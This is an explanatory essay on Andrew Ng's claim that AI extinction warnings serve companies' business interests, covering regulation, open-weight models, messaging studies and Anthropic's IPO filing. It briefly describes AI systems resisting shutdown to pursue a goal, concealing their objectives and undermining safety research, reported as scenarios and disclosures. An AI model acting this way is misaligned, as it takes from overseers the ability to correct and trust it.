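# Andrew Ng's claim that AI doomsday warnings are a business tactic

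## What did Andrew Ng say in New Delhi, and what was he answering?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues that companies exaggerate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for their own benefit. He made this argument on 22 October 2026 at the NDTV World Summit, a conference held in New Delhi by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. He said claims that AI could wipe out humanity are more a business strategy than a genuine warning, and that companies use them to gain publicity, attract investors and shape regulation against free models. A loud public dispute over whether AI might kill everyone had been running for six weeks, and much of what Ng said makes sense only as a reply to it.

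Ng founded and led Google Brain, a research team at Google that worked on neural networks, and later served as chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He co-founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. The World Economic Forum's *Andrew Ng*, a short profile, also lists a teaching post at Stanford and more than 200 papers. He now mostly teaches and invests. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which runs courses on AI, and manages AI Fund, which backs new AI companies. He knows some of his opponents personally. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, noted that Ng had worked with both Dario Amodei and Sam Altman earlier in their careers. Amodei now runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers.

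The summit was a gathering for politics and business more than for AI research. *NDTV World Summit to convene global dialogue for 'A World Between Orders'* (2026), the advance notice from the Indian news agency IANS, listed Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the governor of India's central bank and the founder of the brokerage Zerodha among those due to attend. IANS also covered Ng's session, but *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026) leaves out his remark on extinction and deals only with employment, where he made a similar charge about forecasts of mass job loss. The line about a business strategy is a paraphrase, not a quotation. The exact words matter because calling a claim more a strategy than a genuine warning allows that the person making it may partly believe it, and the wording determines how much. Ng's interview with Bloomberg TV on 17 September,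 five weeks earlier, gives firmer wording for most of the same argument.

Speaking in India probably helped Ng. On 1 October, CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) cited analysts who said that India was not yet pushing the AI frontier, so wider adoption was a more immediate concern for the country than existential danger. Businesses in that position often build on models that others have trained. If foreign governments stopped developers from giving models away, those businesses would lose a cheap supply, so the claim that fear of extinction threatens free models bears on their own costs.

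### The terms of the dispute

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. The Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) sorted the scenarios into two broad kinds. In one, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities and ends up controlling people. In the other, people use AI for destructive purposes.

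The first kind does not require a malicious machine. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026) described a growing number of researchers who think AI could wipe out humans even if its only goal were to make paper clips. The paper clips come from an old thought experiment. A very capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. If nothing in the goal protects humans, their survival is either irrelevant to it or in the way.

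Many warnings about AI concern serious harms short of extinction, such as that AI could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or put a million people out of work. The same speakers often warn of extinction in the same speech, so it is easy to lose track of which kind of warning a critic is attacking.

A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. These models are very expensive to train, and the companies mostly sell access to them, which means customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back without receiving the model itself.

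The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. These are the free models in Ng's claim. They appeal to users partly because they are free, and partly because users don't have to depend on a supplier who might raise the price or withdraw the service.

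That independence troubles people who worry about catastrophe. A frontier company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of strangers have copied, and someone who has the file can train the safeguards out of it. If a legislature required every developer to be able to shut its model down everywhere, a frontier company could probably comply at some expense. For a developer of open-weight models, the same rule would be close to a ban, even if the legislators hadn't considered open-weight models at all.

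Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In the familiar version, an agency slowly adopts the outlook of the industry it oversees. Ng alleges that capture begins before the rules exist, when large companies frighten lawmakers into writing rules that small competitors and open-weight developers cannot meet. This can work without anyone lying, because an executive who sincerely fears AI may still prefer the safety rule that his own company can most easily afford.

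### From a resignation to a reply

The dispute began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing his former employers of gambling with people's lives. The post reached 150 million views, according to Constantin, though that figure measures how widely it was seen, not how many people it persuaded. Within days tech workers were parodying the post, replacing its line about extinction with absurd ones. Outside the industry, the alarm was more serious. On 12 September, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries about cyberattacks and the end of civilisation boiling over in offices and at dinner tables.

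This beginning doesn't fit well with the theory that the warnings are a corporate strategy, because Coxon was leaving a frontier company and attacking it in public. The theory is still partly defensible, since accusing a company of building something lethal also implies that it is building something powerful, which might impress customers. But a company can benefit from an attack it didn't plan. Constantin wrote that Ng read the wave of posts as a campaign, whereas The Next Web's own reporting had found people imitating one another and no coordination.

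On the same Saturday, 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking his industry to slow down. That evening, Puel (2026) presented a full French translation in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* and asked whether the head of Anthropic was changing his doctrine, a compromise that Anthropic had defended since its founding. Amodei (2026) restated the doctrine in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless, so a careful company should succeed commercially and thereby push its rivals to compete on safety.

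Amodei now thought this was not enough. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and that companies should therefore improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could catch up. He was not asking for a halt, and he added that progress would still seem fast.

At the start of the essay, Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks. He does not list extinction, though scenarios that end in it usually begin with losing control of AI. So Coxon's post and the essay were not giving quite the same warning, although Ng's critique groups them as part of one wave. Amodei also anticipated the critique, remarking that Anthropic's efforts to inform the public and its support for regulation had led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory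 capture. Ng made two of those three accusations on television five days later.

Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported their reactions but did not share them. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but disputed that the companies in the race should set its pace. A general slowdown tends to benefit whoever is already ahead, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

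Karpf is as suspicious of the companies as Ng is, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks outsiders should regulate the industry because its executives are self-interested, and a handful of unconstrained companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Ng sees the same self-interest as a reason to distrust the regulation that executives ask for. Evidence of selfish motives won't settle which of them is right, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is and whom a given rule would burden.

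Ng answered on 17 September, telling Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk from AI are "much more science fiction than science". According to Constantin, he also said that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. He had told a US Senate forum much the same in December 2023.

Constantin replied that Europe had already settled the argument in law. Ng wants regulators to put engineering risks first, and a single paragraph in the preamble of the European Union's AI Act names both risks of that kind, such as major accidents in critical sectors, and the loss of control that he dismisses. This is a weak rebuttal, because a legislature can list a danger without having good evidence for it. If Ng is right that companies have talked lawmakers into fearing science fiction, one would expect those fears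 to appear in legislation. The paragraph does show that lawmakers need not choose between the two kinds of risk.

Others joined in over the following days. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero per cent, as IANS's *AI poses ‘zero' pc risk of world’s end by 2030* (2026) reported on 19 September. In India, a month before Ng spoke in New Delhi, Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allowed that Amodei, Altman and Musk might be backing a slowdown for self-serving reasons, but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Ng's framing makes it hard to see that the executives may be acting for themselves and the danger may also be real. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken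 voluntarily.

### What the claim contains

Ng's remark sounds like a single accusation, but it contains at least five claims, and each could be true or false whatever the others turn out to be:

1. Extinction warnings bring publicity to AI companies.
2. Extinction warnings help those companies attract investors.
3. Extinction warnings lead to rules that burden open-weight models.
4. The people who issue the warnings do not believe them.
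5. AI does not in fact threaten human survival.

In New Delhi, Ng made the claims about publicity, investors and regulation. He had already made the ones about publicity and regulation on Bloomberg TV, but Constantin's account of that interview does not include the one about investors. The closest remark is an older one from a conference in New York, recorded in boldstart's *Andrew Ng warns AI hype is distorting its true value*, that talk of wiping out humanity makes companies "look more powerful". Investors may well like companies that look powerful, but that is an inference that would have to be checked against what investors do.

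Each of these assertions also combines a claim about effect with a claim about purpose. Ng says that warnings bring companies publicity and that companies issue them to get it. News coverage, funding rounds and the text of bills can show the effects. The purpose is harder to establish, because a company that warned out of conviction alone would get the same headlines. Internal documents would help, as would cases in which a company issued a warning despite the harm to its own interests.

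Ng contrasts strategy with genuine warning, so a listener could easily conclude that he had called Amodei a liar. As reported, he did not say that, and his argument does not require it, since people can believe a warning and also notice that it is good for business. It is also unclear whom the charge covers. It fits a chief executive with shares to sell much better than it fits Coxon, or an academic researcher who has no product.

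Ng does believe the danger is not real, and he said so when he called the warnings science fiction on Bloomberg TV. But his New Delhi remark, as reported, is about why companies talk about extinction, and it does not show that extinction will not happen. To show that, Ng would need an argument about the machines themselves: what they can do, how they might escape human control, and whether engineers could stop them in time.

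## How has Ng's argument developed?

Ng dismissed fears of hostile machines years before he accused anyone of profiting from them. In 2015 he treated the fear as premature. In October 2023 he first accused large companies of creating it on purpose. Since then he has revised his list of who benefits several times, and he has never quite settled whether those people believe their own warnings.

### Overpopulation on Mars

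In early 2015 Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, and journalists wanted his reaction to warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He told the news site Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day colonise Mars and overcrowd it, he reasoned, but nobody can work productively on that problem now. He guessed that an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but said he didn't know. Robohub (2015) reposted the interview on 27 February, and it is still online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

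This was a fairly modest position, and it assumed that the danger would come from sentient machines. When Garling (2015), in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*, asked him by email whether AI was a threat, Ng answered that software was becoming more intelligent but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. That answers people who fear a machine that becomes conscious and hates them, but it doesn't address the paper-clip scenario, in which a system can do harm without feelings or malice.

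Ng did not yet allege a commercial motive when he told Garling that the hype about killer robots was an "unnecessary distraction" from technology's effect on workers, such as the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States. He repeated the Mars comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, and Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, again reported it alongside a warning about jobs.

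A year later, Ng made an accusation of sorts when he said that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash job displacement, which he considered much more serious, in remarks that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported in March. The accusation most naturally applies to companies that profit from replacing workers and would like the public to worry about something else. It is an odd precursor to his current claim, because he now thinks predictions of mass job loss are exaggerated too.

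### The charge against large companies

By 2023 different people were giving the warning. In May of that year Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement that compared the risks of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, as Business Insider noted. Fusion's interviewer had described Musk and Hawking as people without close knowledge of the technology, but nobody could say that of the executives who were building it. Anyone who still thought the fear baseless now had to explain why well-informed people expressed it, and much of what Ng has written since reads as an attempt to do so.

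Ng first made the argument in a Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, sent out on 25 October in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter (The Batch, 2023). He had sought out people who worried that AI could cause human extinction and asked them how it could happen. Some described a criminal using AI to make a bioweapon. Others thought AI might wipe out humans without noticing, much as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found the arguments vague and wrote that they amounted to "it could happen".

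Ng accepted that many of these people were sincere, but wrote that others had a financial incentive to spread fear. Individuals could earn speaking fees, non-profits could raise money, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. He discussed large companies separately, saying that they employed lobbyists who wanted governments to require licences for large models. He added that some of these companies would rather not compete with open source, his usual term for open-weight models and the software around them. As evidence that the fear did harm, he cited high-school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company his AI Fund had invested in, who felt apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction.

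Within a week Ng had put the charge much more bluntly. He told The Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He was now accusing companies of causing the fear, not just taking advantage of it. He named no companies, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped establish modern neural networks, soon replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

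Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, took Ng's side in more careful words. He told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent researcher, were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. This is a better argument than the one in Ng's interview because it doesn't require Hinton to be lying, or even to have anything to sell, so his resignation from Google is no evidence against it.

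Ng gave a fuller version to the US Senate on 6 December 2023, at a forum on AI risk that Senator Chuck Schumer hosted. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) lists large companies first among the groups with motives to promote fear of AI. Ng wrote that they were interested in "hyping up fear" to bring about licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Non-profits and individuals came next, with the same motives he had given in October. He left out legislators, who had been on the October list. He again allowed that some of the people promoting such fears were sincere.

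Ng supported the charge by describing incentives. He cited no internal documents and no executive who warned of the danger in public but dismissed it in private. His more concrete evidence concerned the danger itself, which he put at about one in 10 million over a century. This evidence included a small experiment that he described a week later in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a software function that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon emissions and mentioned that humans were their biggest cause. He reworded the prompt many times, but the model never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

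The test was an advance on Ng's 2015 position because it addressed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A model can do this without being conscious or cruel. But the test was easy to pass, because the catastrophic option was labelled as such and GPT-4 had no long task to pursue and little ability to devise its own approach.

### Applications and technology

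Ng's Senate statement also described the regulation he would welcome. He compared AI models to electric motors, which are a technology, while the blenders and electric cars that contain them are applications. A regulator can work out whether a blender is safe because its use is known, but a motor has so many uses that asking whether it is safe hardly makes sense. Ng therefore thinks governments should write rules for the medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars that use AI, and should not regulate the underlying models.

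On this basis, Ng objected to compute thresholds, which give developers extra legal duties when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. A White House order had recently used one. Ng thought this was like judging motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower motor, but either can run equipment in a laboratory that makes bioweapons.

Ng would impose heavier duties on AI systems with more users. A chatbot with 100 million users can mislead far more people than a research project with 100, and the company behind it can better afford to comply. He also wanted large platforms to open their data to agencies, academics and journalists, and the government to fund its own experts to estimate the risks. These proposals would apply to the biggest companies, so they are hard to dismiss as opposition to all regulation. However, the number of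 users is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, since one capable person is enough to use a system as a weapon.

In 2024 Ng used these ideas to oppose SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed that autumn. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) objected that the bill might make developers liable for what strangers did with their models. He argued that if motor makers were liable for guided bombs that used their motors, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and everyone would lose blenders and dialysis machines.

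A second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), dealt with the bill's compliance requirements. Developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of harms that even leading researchers disagreed about. An unelected board of five could adjust the computing threshold for modified models, and Ng expected vested interests to lobby the board. Open-source projects often have no revenue to pay lawyers, auditors and lobbyists.

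Ng's distinction is less clear than the motor comparison suggests. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he endorsed the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is a property of applications, not models. Yet his GPT-4 experiment tested a model, and he credited the result to how developers had trained it. He could answer that training prevents accidents while rules on applications deter malice, but he conceded in the same letter, which opposed SB 1047, that there is no known defence against someone retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. Users of the open models he wants to protect can therefore remove the kind of safeguard that reassured him about GPT-4.

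He has also made exceptions. He considered a deliberate bioweapon attack the main doomsday risk worth more study, and proposed a rule on an application: stricter customer screening by companies that manufacture organisms. But he also saw a case for restricting how developers build models, by keeping classified or hard-to-find knowledge out of training data if models turned out to reveal it. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (June 2026), he called a White House order with guidance for frontier developers a "reasonable compromise", though a close call. In practice he seems to hold a strong presumption against regulating models, which sufficiently specific evidence can overcome.

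### The psychology of alarm

Ng sounded more combative after the veto. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) blamed "science fiction narratives" that some parts of society used to advance their agendas. Four weeks later he wrote *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his most careful account of why people warn of AI doom. The letter first appeared in the Halloween issue of The Batch on 30 October 2024, though copies circulated in December 2025.

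It begins with five incentives for raising alarm about AI. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors. A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors, reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Two years later, in New Delhi, Ng made this claim about investors less directly. Alarm is also a cheap way to get publicity. It lets a company present its own product as the safe one, or a legislator pose as a protector. New rules also create customers for businesses that help others comply with them. Ng linked to one example of this last incentive, a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047. The original issue called the conflict "undisclosed", but the copy on DeepLearning.AI's website omits that word.

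He then described a cause of alarmism other than money. He had seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He attributed this in some cases to commitment and consistency bias, the tendency to feel bound by what one has already said.

This bears on whether Ng thinks the people giving the warnings are insincere. Someone whose views have grown stronger through praise usually believes them. The effect of consistency is less clear, since it might change what someone believes or only what they are willing to say in public. Ng's Senate statement had already offered an explanation that clearly concerns honest error and doesn't depend on any reward. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argued that people who are asked about a vivid disaster picture it and then overestimate its probability, and that some AI scientists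 do the same with extinction.

Ng also wrote that the motives behind any particular person's actions are "hard to guess", and that he would rather argue about a policy's effects than speculate about its supporters. This is good advice, but he didn't follow it very well in his New Delhi remark. In the passage about motives, he also declared his commitment to open source.

### The accusation in 2026

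The next version of Ng's argument accused a much wider range of people. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the lead letter in the 27 March issue of The Batch (2026), described an "anti-AI coalition" of organisations, lobbyists, politicians and attention-seekers, along with companies that wanted either regulatory capture or a reputation for powerful technology. Ng also made a new accusation, that campaigners chose their arguments by how well they worked. He cited a British study that had tested which messages alarm the public, and he concluded that campaigners were moving from extinction to warfare, the environment, jobs and children because those subjects were more effective.

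Ng still said that he respected anyone with a sincere fear of extinction. "Coalition" is a loose word for this group, because campaigners against data centres and the companies that need them want opposite things, even if both say that AI is dangerous. Ng also believed that his side had beaten back the extinction argument, but within six months it was more prominent than ever.

In the letter, Ng cited oil companies as a precedent. He wrote that they spent years spreading fear of nuclear energy, and that the resulting restrictions led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution by other fuels. The parallel is imperfect because the oil companies were attacking a rival product, while a frontier company that warns about AI is partly warning about its own. The parallel is closer if the real target is open-weight models. Ng also endorsed a White House proposal to override state laws that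 limit AI development, which would leave campaigners with fewer legislatures to persuade.

On 28 August he made the commercial case again on Silicon Valley Girl, a podcast by Marina Mogilko. NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客:AI 恐慌是被制造出来的* (2026), a Chinese digest, reproduces long passages in English. Ng narrowed the blame to "a handful of leading AI companies". A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model finds it "really inconvenient", he said, when someone else gives one away. He traced much of the misinformation about AI to an attempt at publicity and regulatory capture that began two or three years earlier. But Ng was already answering the same fear in 2015, long before any company had a billion-dollar chatbot to protect, so commercial motives might explain why the warnings have become so loud, but not where they came from.

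Mogilko also asked him about Bengio's worry that people could not control an AI smarter than themselves. Ng replied that nobody can control an aircraft perfectly either, because the wind always pushes it around. Early aircraft crashed and killed people, engineers learned from the crashes, and flying became safe enough that most passengers hardly think about it. He expects AI to become safer in the same way, as developers increase its abilities carefully, measure what goes wrong in a controlled setting and correct it. People who fear extinction would object that aviation could recover from its crashes. The comparison holds only if dangerous faults show up while they are still small and developers fix them before advancing further.

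In the Bloomberg interview three weeks later, Ng made the same accusation about the new wave of warnings. Constantin remarked that his wording had barely changed since the Senate forum. That is fair for what he said about the large companies, but the version she reported did not include his point about psychology.

### The argument at its strongest

Ng has never laid out the whole argument in one place. Its strongest version includes a premise about the danger itself but does not claim that the people giving the warnings are lying, because he has repeatedly conceded that many of them are sincere.

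1. A few companies have spent billions of dollars training models and sell access to them. Free open-weight models threaten that income.
2. Talk of extinction brings these companies publicity and makes their technology look powerful to investors.
3. The same talk encourages legislators to regulate models instead of applications. Licences, reporting duties and liability for other people's misuse weigh more heavily on small and open-weight developers than on large companies.
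4. Attention, money and the wish to be consistent all push people towards stronger warnings, including people who believe what they say. The number and standing of those who warn is therefore weak evidence of danger.
5. Nobody has described a specific and plausible route from AI to human extinction, and engineers can keep AI under good enough control by correcting faults as its abilities grow.
6. Rules on applications, together with transparency from companies that reach large audiences, can deal with the serious harms that remain.

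If all six hold, governments should not restrict open-weight models because of extinction warnings, however sincerely people give them.

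## Do extinction warnings bring publicity and investors?

Ng's claims about publicity and investors depend on the same inference. When an executive says that AI could one day kill everyone, listeners conclude that the company's technology must be very capable, since a weak system could hardly do that. Such technology could presumably also do work that customers will pay for, and investors who expect larger revenue later will pay more for a share of the company now.

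Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, a scathing article in the British trade press, argues that the fear of missing out also attracted investors. It says executives such as Altman and Amodei told everyone that a few people were about to become very rich while the rest lost their livelihoods, and that investors put in money to be among the few.

Each step in this chain can fail. A system may be dangerous because it is unreliable, and customers don't want unreliable systems. A capable product may earn little if rivals sell something just as good. Legislators who believe the warning may also restrict the product before it earns anything.

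### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

People suspected AI companies of using alarm as advertising well before the current dispute. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English, but declined to publish the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published a much smaller version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Newspapers reported that the company had built a text generator too dangerous to publish, and some AI researchers accused it of seeking attention.

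GPT-2 looks harmless now, so the episode has become a standard example of crying wolf. But OpenAI had warned about fake text, not extinction, and better models did later make fake text common and easy to produce. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, in the middle of the staged release. The warning may have helped attract the money, but OpenAI had also created a profit-making arm in March, and the deal gave Microsoft a large customer for its cloud computers. The order of events doesn't show which of these mattered.

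In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and merely adds that the results will be terrible. For example, a critic who says that an app controls its users' minds concedes that the app works extremely well. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, who also get attention this way. Ng goes further and accuses the sellers of now supplying the criticism themselves.

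Coxon's resignation post shows how closely a warning can resemble a sales pitch. Samrat X and Sharma quoted its prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight", the second half of which could be used to sell the product. But Coxon was attacking the company, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that he exaggerated. Criticism that repeats a seller's claim is hype only if the claim is false, so it matters whether the products can do what the warnings imply.

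### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

One recent warning concerned abilities that outsiders could partly check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations to let them repair their software first. This initiative, called Project Glasswing, cost over $100 million.

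Sceptics saw Anthropic's Mythos announcement as a repeat of GPT-2. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". The expert didn't doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it. Marcus did not dismiss the announcement, because he thought a model could do harm without being generally intelligent.

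Some outsiders did get to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, including the AI Security Institute, a British government body that ran it through hacking exercises and simulated attacks on computer networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models at a time when all of them were improving quickly. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it at all. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, stressed that the institute could not determine from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

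The fullest check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, an independent research group. It separates two skills that Anthropic's announcement had combined. One is finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software. The other is developing exploits, which means working out how to use a known weakness, for example by finding an input that lets an attacker run their own code.

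Epoch AI found a real jump in exploit capability. Its researchers combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called equally good, was about three months ahead. The sceptics' view was partly understandable, because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

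The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations were searching much harder than before. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools.

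Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. If they were available to everyone, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

In this case, it was sound to infer that a dangerous model was also a capable one, because a model that is better at breaking into software is better at a skilled job that security companies pay for. The announcement also brought Anthropic valuable publicity, since partners including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks reported how well the model or comparable models performed. Ng could fairly say that the warning worked as advertising, but it advertised something the product could largely do, rather than a danger invented to make the product look strong.

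The result doesn't easily apply to extinction warnings. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was a specific claim about an existing model, and just over two months later Epoch AI could say which half of it was well supported. Most extinction warnings concern systems that nobody has built, which makes it harder for an honest company to prove its case and less likely that a company will be embarrassed for exaggerating.

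### Attention and what people do with it

Extinction warnings clearly attract attention. Coxon's post got 150 million views, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* noted that even the singer Sheryl Crow had joined the conversation by the end of the week. Constantin cited The Next Web's finding of imitation without coordination, which counts against the idea that companies arranged any of this.

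Amodei did respond quickly. According to Samrat X and Sharma, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and Hassabis later joined Altman and Musk in endorsing his essay. An accusation against the industry became a discussion in which its leaders appeared as the responsible parties, though they needn't have planned it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article hostile to the companies, AlgorithmWatch considers a secret agreement less likely than executives noticing that talk of existential risk was effective and continuing it. This version of Ng's charge is more believable, and The Next Web's finding doesn't contradict it.

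In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng cited a British study and concluded from it that the extinction message had "largely failed", which complicates the claim that extinction warnings bring publicity. He did not name the group that ran the study, but the closest match is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, describes the trial. The researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored highest at 100, followed by job loss at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14, the lowest of all. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean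 that 14% of readers were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that were already happening.

Ng's remark about children fits a different study better. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to anything in their own lives.

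Both studies were about getting people to act rather than persuading them. Social Change Lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, started from the observation that most people already worry about AI but few do anything about it. The LessWrong essay also mentions experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe. People can therefore believe the extinction message without acting on it, so Ng's "largely failed" is right about mobilisation but probably wrong about belief.

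The application does support one of Ng's complaints, since Social Change Lab openly promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. But campaigners need people to sign petitions and press politicians, while a company that wants to look powerful needs people to be impressed and would prefer that they didn't lobby anyone. A message that frightens people without prompting them to act is close to ideal for such a company. The low score for extinction therefore doesn't refute Ng's claim about publicity, though it does make extinction a poor choice of message for any company hoping that a public outcry will bring about regulation.

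### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, four days after Ng spoke in New Delhi, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company selling shares to the public must describe itself to potential investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly do its own safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that some models have become better at concealing their objectives. It said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

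The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing was unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker not known for extinction warnings, wrote 50,400 words, so much of the length may reflect how lawyers now write these documents.

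The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of marketing because the law largely dictates such disclosures. A company selling shares in the United States must disclose the significant risks to an investment, and shareholders who lose money can sue if the prospectus left one out, so lawyers prefer to include too much. Anthropic also had a particular reason to be frank. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) noted that Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers, had publicly estimated a probability above 10% that AI could kill humans within the next decade. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out in advance that if the company played down the danger, a current employee would be on record contradicting it.

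For the same reason, the risk section can't show that Anthropic is sincere. A company that thought the danger was nonsense would still have to mention it once its own staff were discussing it in public.

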